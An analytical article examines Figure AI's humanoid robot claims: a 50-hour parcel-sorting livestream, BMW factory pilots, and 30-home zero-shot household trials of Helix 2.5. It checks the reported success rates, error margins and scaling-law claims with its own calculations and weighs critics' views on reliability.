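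Adcock told Bloomberg that the company's goal was to turn 90% of packages the right way for scanning, so the actual rate may still have been lower. At 90%, the robots would have made a mistake about every 30 seconds, or 6,000 times in 60,000 packages.

The test was also easier than work in a sorting centre. Investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop carrying the same packages past the robot repeatedly. If the robot placed a package the wrong way up, it would have another chance on the next lap, whereas a real centre would need some way to deal with the error. The loop also limited variety. If it held 300 packages, for example, the robots would have handled each one about 200 times in 50 hours.

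Accounts differ on how often the robots changed over. Adcock described four-hour battery cycles, after which a robot calls for a replacement and walks off to charge. Alan reported a change every hour and suspected that the robots needed to cool down as well as recharge. Both could be right if the battery lasts four hours but heat forces an earlier break. Over the 50 hours, hourly changes would mean about 50 handovers, compared with about 12 at four-hour intervals. Either way, if the three robots shared the work equally, each sorted for about 17 hours.

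### Disputes about the livestream

At one point a robot seemed to touch its head, which some viewers took as a sign that a hidden operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* rejected the theory, partly because Figure "has no reason to lie". That argument is weak because Figure needs customers and investors, which gives it an obvious reason to lie.

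Adcock's explanation is better because viewers can check it against the recording. He said the robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns left to fetch packages. A movement that recurs at every left turn is more likely to be a learned habit than the result of a person adjusting a headset. The policy might have learned it from an operator, because imitation learning can copy useless movements along with useful ones.

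Faking the run would also have required operators to work in shifts for more than two days, handling a package every three seconds. Figure could have organised that, but it would have been much harder than faking a four-minute film. Alan also raised the possibility that a cautious company might have recorded the "live" stream in advance, but he offered no evidence that Figure did.

Some also questioned whether the achievement mattered. Howard found the length of the run impressive but said the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics work, because they handled only a small part of the sorting process. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of rival Agility Robotics, said, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to Agility's Digit robots, which work for customers including Amazon and the logistics company GXO.

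Working at a customer's site is a tougher test than running a conveyor at headquarters, but the jobs may not be equivalent. At one warehouse, Agility agreed to have its robots move containers, which doesn't require finding a barcode on a crumpled envelope.

### The one-hour parcel film of 2025

Figure had released a one-hour film in June 2025 of a Figure 02 handling parcels with the first Helix. That robot also had to turn barcodes face down, and it had learned to pat plastic packaging flat so that a scanner could read the label.

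| | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | One Figure 02 | Three Figure 03s taking turns |
| Software | First Helix | Helix 02 |
| Length | One hour | About 50 hours with published counts |
| Time per package | 4.05 to 4.31 seconds in Figure's tests | About 3 seconds |
| Barcodes facing the right way | 92% to 95% in Figure's tests | Not published; the goal was 90% |

Figure's headline results for 2025 were 4.05 seconds per package and about 95% accuracy, but the detailed results show they came from different versions of the network. One version took 4.31 seconds with 94.4% accuracy, a percentage that Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour* repeated. A larger version took 4.05 seconds, with accuracy "above 92%".

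The 2026 robots may have given up more accuracy for speed, which can be worthwhile. A robot that takes 4.05 seconds per package with 92% accuracy places about 818 packages an hour correctly. A robot that takes three seconds would need only 68% accuracy to match that, but it would make many more mistakes. Even at 90% accuracy, it would misplace 120 packages an hour, compared with about 71 for the slower robot.

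Figure also published controlled comparisons for the 2025 system, which it hasn't done for any of the Helix 02 household films. When it increased the demonstrations from 10 to 60 hours, the time per package fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds and errors fell from 11.8% to 5.6%. If each further sixfold increase in data cut errors by the same proportion, reaching 99% accuracy would take almost 4,000 hours of demonstrations, although an estimate based on two measurements is unreliable.

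The tests revealed faults that an edited film could hide. Earlier versions sometimes paused for a long time because the policy could not track how long it had been in the same state. Adding memory and a history of the robot's own movements fixed this.

The same account confirms that the first Helix predicted short sequences of movements, which makes it more likely that Helix 02 does too.

### Figure 02 at BMW

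Figure 02 had already worked for much longer at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts in an eleven-month pilot that ended in 2025. It took parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them together. It had to position them to within 5 mm.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts. Each cycle involved three parts, so the robot completed about 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars if each car needed one cycle.

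Dividing the hours by the cycles gives an average of 150 seconds per cycle, although the job required 84 seconds. The robot may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't prove that it was too slow. "Eleven months" also overstates how long the robot worked full time. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays, and Figure itself mentions six months of daily operation.

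Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. It hasn't published results for either target. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift would contain 240 cycles, so 99% accuracy would still allow two faulty cycles.

During the deployment, the forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Figure says it is hard to design because it has to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space that must also stay cool. For Figure 03, the company removed moving cables and a circuit board from the wrist.

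Adcock had made the project sound much larger in February 2025, when he wrote that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time and that, until March, it had practised outside production hours. Assembly Magazine (2025) later reported that two robots had taken part in the pilot.

This matters for the parcel run because Adcock is the main source for the claim that nobody intervened. BMW could correct his account of Spartanburg, but no customer could do the same for the parcel run because Figure streamed it from its own building.

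### Helix 02 at a customer's factory

Helix 02 now also runs in a trial at Spartanburg. Torka announced the project for BMW in June 2026 in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. A Figure 03 takes unsorted parts from large containers and arranges them on a trolley for the assembly line, a job called sequencing. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the workers who fit the parts.

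Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* confirms that the robot uses Helix 02. The BMW job uses more of the software's abilities than parcel sorting does, because the robot has to pull a heavy cart, and to step and shift its weight while placing parts in their slots.

Figure calls this a "first demonstration", and a BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*) that the company was still validating the application and gathering experience. The spokesperson gave no target for the number of robots. Two robots can take turns, each working four to five hours before recharging, which suggests that the hourly changes Alan saw in the parcel run weren't due to battery life. Neither company has published an error rate for the new job or the number of parts the robots have handled.

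## Counted trials in thirty homes

The living-room and bedroom films did not show how often Figure's robots succeed or whether they can work outside the rooms they trained in. Figure tested both in September 2026, but with a successor, Helix 2.5. On 17 September, Adcock (2026) announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots were "doing tasks without any new training", and linked to a write-up titled *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Epoch AI had pointed out in February that robot makers rarely test their robots in new settings, so this experiment was unusually useful.

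The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

### The rules

A Figure 03 robot put scattered toys in a basket, folded towels and made a bed. For each chore, it used a separate version of the base model, trained on recordings made elsewhere. "Zero-shot" here means that the home and the objects were new to the robot, although the chore was not.

Each version stayed the same in all 30 homes. According to PyTorchKR, Figure did not use results from the homes to choose which version to test. Training produces many saved versions of a network, and picking the one that happens to do best in the test homes would inflate its score.

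Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding in advance. It used an AI model to check whether any appeared in the recordings of the chores, and people reviewed the results. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in the homes. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put down the towels without controlling their creases or direction, or messed up the bedding.

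Helix 2.5 was first trained on Index, Figure's collection of filmed human activity. The table compares it with a network trained without that first stage. Each network attempted each chore 140 times.

| Chore | Required for success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
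| Make the bed | Both pillows and both comforter corners at the top of the bed, comforter spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the comforter | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| All 420 trials | | | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

Figure gave no partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. A run that left one toy under the sofa therefore counted the same as one in which somebody had to stop the robot, though an owner would see a big difference.

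The time limits were generous. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes a film in which the robot clears a room in about a minute and a half. It misses the last object, then tries again from another angle. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes. At five minutes a run, Helix 2.5's 140 towel trials alone would last almost 12 hours, so the video can't contain every trial unless Figure sped it up. It shows viewers many runs but doesn't let them check the count of 237 successes.

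Antipov (2026) pointed out in *Зашел, огляделся, навёл порядок. Гуманоид Figure адаптируется к неизвестной обстановке без подсказок* that Figure chose the criteria and ran the tests itself, with no independent replication. That is a serious limitation, but the criteria were strict. Figure could have reported a more flattering number by giving credit for each toy.

### How precise is 56%?

If every trial were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

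0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) = 0.564 ± 0.047

which gives a range of about 52% to 61%. The ranges for single chores are wider, at roughly 32% to 48% for toys, 54% to 70% for towels and 59% to 75% for beds. The robot was clearly worse at completing the toy chore, but the difference between towels and beds could be chance.

Trials in the same home aren't fully independent, because a low sofa or a narrow gap beside the bed can make the robot fail repeatedly. The 420 trials in 30 homes averaged 14 per home. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.1, the 420 trials would carry about as much information as 183 independent ones, and the range would widen to 49–64%. That range applies only to homes like those in the test. Figure chose rental properties in one region, and the writer for 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

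In the launch video, Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, emphasised that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), another Chinese account of the test. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a robot that succeeded only 20% of the time in a home would still have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials. Even the network without Index, at 8%, would be expected to succeed at least once in about 21 of the 30 homes. Success rates for each home would show much more clearly whether a few difficult homes caused most of the failures.

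Figure's text gives a 9% success rate for the network without Index, and several reports repeat this, but the 35 successes in its chart amount to 8.3%. The mistake, if it is one, makes Figure's improvement look slightly smaller. The counts imply that Index multiplied the success rate by 6.8, compared with 6.2 for the rounded percentages in the text.

### Success with each object

The calculation used for the 61 dishwasher actions also works here. If the robot handles each of n objects correctly with probability p, it completes the whole chore with probability pⁿ. For the towels, p⁴ = 0.62, so p is about 0.89. The same calculation for the other chores, with 14 toys and four bedding placements, gives:

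| | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Each towel | 54% | 89% |
| Each toy | 81% | 94% |
| Each pillow or comforter corner | 58% | 91% |

The toy chore has the lowest success rate in the trials but the highest rate per object. The robot has to pick up all 14 toys to succeed, so the low rate probably doesn't mean it is worse at picking up a toy than at folding a towel.

The gain from Index is sixfold or sevenfold under all-or-nothing scoring, which makes the improvement look larger than it does per object. Failures per object fell to between a third and a quarter of their previous rate, which is still a large improvement.

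These rates are estimates because failures are probably linked. If the robot sometimes got stuck and left half the toys on the floor, its success rate per toy in the other runs must have been above 94%. If failures were independent, a failed toy run would leave only one or two toys behind on average. An owner would find that much less annoying than they might expect from a 40% success rate.

### Filming people at work

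Figure launched the data collection app behind Index in May 2026 without putting its name on it, and announced the project publicly on 25 August. Contributors film themselves doing ordinary tasks at home or at work, such as making beds, stocking shelves or clearing restaurant tables. Customers can also book a contributor to do their chores. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company first tried to buy such data, but suppliers could not provide enough variety, quality or volume.

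By the time of the announcement, contributors in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, just under a dollar per video. About 44,000 people were active each week, and the app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, which works out to an average of about seven hours per person per week. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that by October more than 90,000 people were contributing each week and the rate had reached 35 minutes per second.

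The raw total overstates the amount of useful data, because people can submit poor recordings or repeat the same easy task for money. Figure describes five stages of processing:

1. Automatic filters reject videos with technical or visual faults, or with unsuitable content.
2. Human analysts check samples from individual users for attempts to cheat the filters.
3. Software converts each segment into a list of numbers that describes its content, and discards segments too similar to ones already accepted.
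4. Quotas and automatic grouping stop common tasks from dominating the collection.
5. Software writes text descriptions of each recording at several levels of detail.

After that, 1,000 hours contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. That averages less than three hours per task, whereas Figure recorded 60 hours of parcel sorting alone in 2025. Index has much more variety than a robot company could easily record with its own machines.

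A video of a person folding a towel doesn't contain a robot's joint angles or motor commands, and Figure doesn't explain in its introduction to Index how it learns from video without them. It could estimate the person's hand and body movements from the images and train the network to predict what comes next, as Han and colleagues did for the Unitree G1. Figure then uses recordings of each chore to turn the general knowledge from video into robot actions.

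None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for training, 腾讯科技 reports. Figure presents this as evidence that the model learned general skills instead of practicing the tested chores. But at 35 minutes per second, one day's uploads total 50,400 hours before filtering, and 1.90% of that is about 960 hours, almost twice the training set of the first Helix. The model may well have seen far more towel folding in Index than in the task-specific recordings.

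### A weak opponent for Index

The network without Index had the same architecture, training settings and task-specific data as Helix 2.5. According to 爱范儿, Figure also ran the evaluation blind, which presumably means that the people scoring a trial didn't know which network controlled the robot. The success rates were 8% and 56%, so the scorers could probably have guessed which was which after a few trials. But the gap of 48 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance or slightly biased scoring, so training on Index helped.

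The comparison doesn't show how much better Index is than the method it replaced. The network without Index started from random parameters, so it had to learn even what a towel looks like from the recordings of the chore. Helix 02 had a better starting point, an existing vision-language model. Figure has reported no trial in the 30 homes using a network that started from such a model.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments on the Unitree G1, a policy that started from a vision-language model did better than one that started from random parameters, but worse than one already trained on robots. If the pattern is similar for Figure 03, a network that started like Helix 02 would have scored between 8% and 56% in the homes.

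### What Figure disclosed about Helix 02

Figure directly compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on site. In that comparison, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task-specific data, none of it from the test homes.

腾讯科技, 爱范儿 and 智东西 all describe this comparison without naming the task or giving the number of trials or either model's score, so Helix 02's success rate is still missing. They also leave some doubt about what Figure compared. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often across 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site. If that is right, and the task was one of the three chores scored by the same rules, Helix 02 succeeded between 40% and 67% of the time in a place it had trained in. Figure might instead have measured both models at one site before taking Helix 2.5 to the homes, in which case the shared rate could be higher.

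A success rate of around half would fit the films, which show only single takes. But the dishwasher run was much longer than any of the three chores. If picking up a toy and dropping it in the basket count as two actions, 94% per toy means about 97% per action, and at that rate a robot would complete the dishwasher run's 61 actions in only one attempt out of seven. Helix 02 may have done better in a kitchen it knew, but nobody outside Figure can check.

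If Helix 02 needs D hours of recordings in each home, thirty homes would take 30D hours. Helix 2.5 used half of D for all thirty, or one-sixtieth as much. Figure says that specifying a behaviour took half as much data while the range of deployment grew 30 times. The "30 times" is the number of homes in the test, so it doesn't measure any limit on where the robot can work. The calculation also leaves out the cost of Index, which a company can spread over every chore and every customer.

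In January, Figure had said that training S0 in simulation enabled "direct transfer to real robots and generalization across the fleet". Generalization across the fleet means that the same balance controller works on different copies of the robot. The claim does not cover whether S1 can find and grasp objects in an unfamiliar room.

None of the three chores involved breakable objects, running water, or a dishwasher or other appliance, so the trials give little idea of how either model would perform the January task in an unfamiliar kitchen.

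### A scaling law for prediction error

A language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as data and computing power grow, so developers can often predict how much a larger training run will improve a model before paying for it. Figure says it has found the same kind of curve for a humanoid that learns from human recordings.

Figure trained four models on different amounts of data from Index. Each model's data was twice as large as the previous one's and contained all of it. Model size and the later training on robot tasks stayed the same. Figure then measured how far each model's predicted next actions were from the recorded ones, using recordings it had not trained on. This error, the held-out action-prediction loss, fell with every doubling of the data.

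A common formula for such curves is

L(D) = L∞ + a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data, L is the loss, and L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data. The constants a and b set how far and how quickly the loss falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three smaller models had losses of 0.500, 0.460 and 0.430. The first doubling lowered the loss by 0.040 and the second by 0.030, three-quarters as much. The formula predicts that the third will lower it by 0.0225, to 0.4075.

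Figure made a prediction of this kind for its largest model, and the error was 0.54% of the total fall in loss between the smallest and largest models. In the invented example, where the total fall is 0.0925, the error would be 0.0005. The forecast was accurate, but it is only one forecast, over an eightfold range. As 腾讯科技 notes, Figure varied only the amount of data, so the result doesn't show that larger models would also do better.

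The curve also doesn't show how often a robot finishes a chore. Loss is averaged over every recorded moment, and most moments are easy, so it can be low even if the model errs in the fraction of a second when the fingers close and a towel can slip. Loss also penalises harmless differences. If the person in the recording starts folding at the left edge and the model would start at the right, the model's error is large even though both methods work. Each prediction starts from a recorded moment, so the loss doesn't measure how a robot's own errors build up.

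Some outlets did not make this distinction. 爱范儿 wrote that the robot's performance in unfamiliar environments grew predictably with the amount of data, and Fox wrote that the model's performance "improved consistently". Figure's success counts compare only two conditions, with Index and without it, which are too few to establish the shape of a curve. Figure could have tested the claim by running all four models in the homes, but at 420 trials each, that would have taken 1,680 trials, which may be why it measured loss instead.

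The robotics start-up Generalist reported a scaling law before Figure did, with its GEN-0 model in 2025, according to 极客公园. Figure's claim to be first is narrower and concerns the transfer from human recordings to a humanoid.

In early September, the cloud computing company Nscale announced that it would supply Figure with at least $3.5 billion of computing power, and the two plan to increase this to more than $6 billion. The first of up to 100,000 Nvidia chips should arrive in the second half of 2027. Nscale also bought a stake in Figure. The spending makes sense if lower prediction error leads to reliable housework. The published results make this plausible, but they don't show how much data it would take to get from 56% to 90%.

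### The dispute over reliability

Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, responded that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. He objected that the robot had failed almost half the time. A household that wanted its toys put away every evening would get a completely tidy room on fewer than three evenings a week.

Sunday's robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold a garment. 极客公园 cautions against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, because each of Sunday's attempts involved a single garment, while each of Figure's involved four towels that also had to end up in a basket. At that rate, Sunday's robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. The gap is still large after adjusting for the number of items, as it works out to about one failure in 112 garments for Sunday and one in nine towels for Figure.

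The conversion can't correct for other differences between the tests. Figure's robot stands on legs, and it worked with new towels on unfamiliar surfaces under its own time limits. Finding out which robot folds more reliably would require testing both robots with the same laundry in the same homes.

Nikolai Ensslen, who also has a commercial interest, made a more fundamental criticism. Ensslen co-founded Synapticon, which makes motion control systems for robots, and now develops humanoid systems. Ensslen welcomed Figure's decision to publish its success rates, but argued that they prove imitation learning does not generalise. Ensslen defines a system that generalises as one that works every time in a new place. By that definition, a robot that fails in 44% of trials does not generalise.

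This definition combines general unreliability with trouble in new places. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time in new homes has trouble with new places if it succeeds 99% of the time where it trained, but is just unreliable if it also succeeds 56% of the time there. The two can't be told apart unless Figure publishes Helix 2.5's success rate in a home where it trained. The comparison with Helix 02 is the nearest substitute. If 爱范儿 describes it correctly, much of the failure came from general unreliability, and Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from the 56%.

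The network without Index gives Ensslen better support. It learned only by imitating recordings of each chore, and it almost always failed in new homes. But Helix 2.5 also learned from recorded behaviour and did far better, which suggests that imitation generalises much better from broad data than from narrow data.

极客公园 links the severity of these reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6, which changed what some engineers expect from generalisation. A model of that kind can work out an unfamiliar task from context, try something and revise its approach. Critics suspect that robot policies such as Helix only match images to movements, and so repeat a failing movement without identifying why it failed. Helix 2.5 does sometimes step back after a failed grasp, change its stance or walk around the bed to finish from the other side. It can therefore recover from some failures, but it could have learned this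 from recordings of people doing the same.

In Figure's favor, a full-sized humanoid walked into homes it had no data from and finished long chores more than half the time. It had to balance while reaching across a bed, unlike the wheeled robots that had done chores in unfamiliar homes in 2025. This time Figure also published its failures. 极客公园 remarks that Ensslen's verdict would have seemed too harsh a few years earlier.

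爱范儿 adds that a robot can try again after a failed attempt. If attempts were independent, a second try would raise the success rate from 56% to 81%, and a third to 92%. A second try at tidying might even be easier if only one or two toys are left. But the obstacle that caused the first failure will often still be there, and trying again doesn't help if the robot has broken something or a person had to stop it for safety.

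Rented homes also lack some of the mess people live with. 爱范儿 mentions Lego on the carpet and charging cables between the sofa cushions, and would find home trials more attractive if the robot could do 10 to 12 chores successfully 80% to 90% of the time. To complete the toy chore 90% of the time, the robot could fail with only about one toy in 133. In the September trials, it failed with roughly one in 16.
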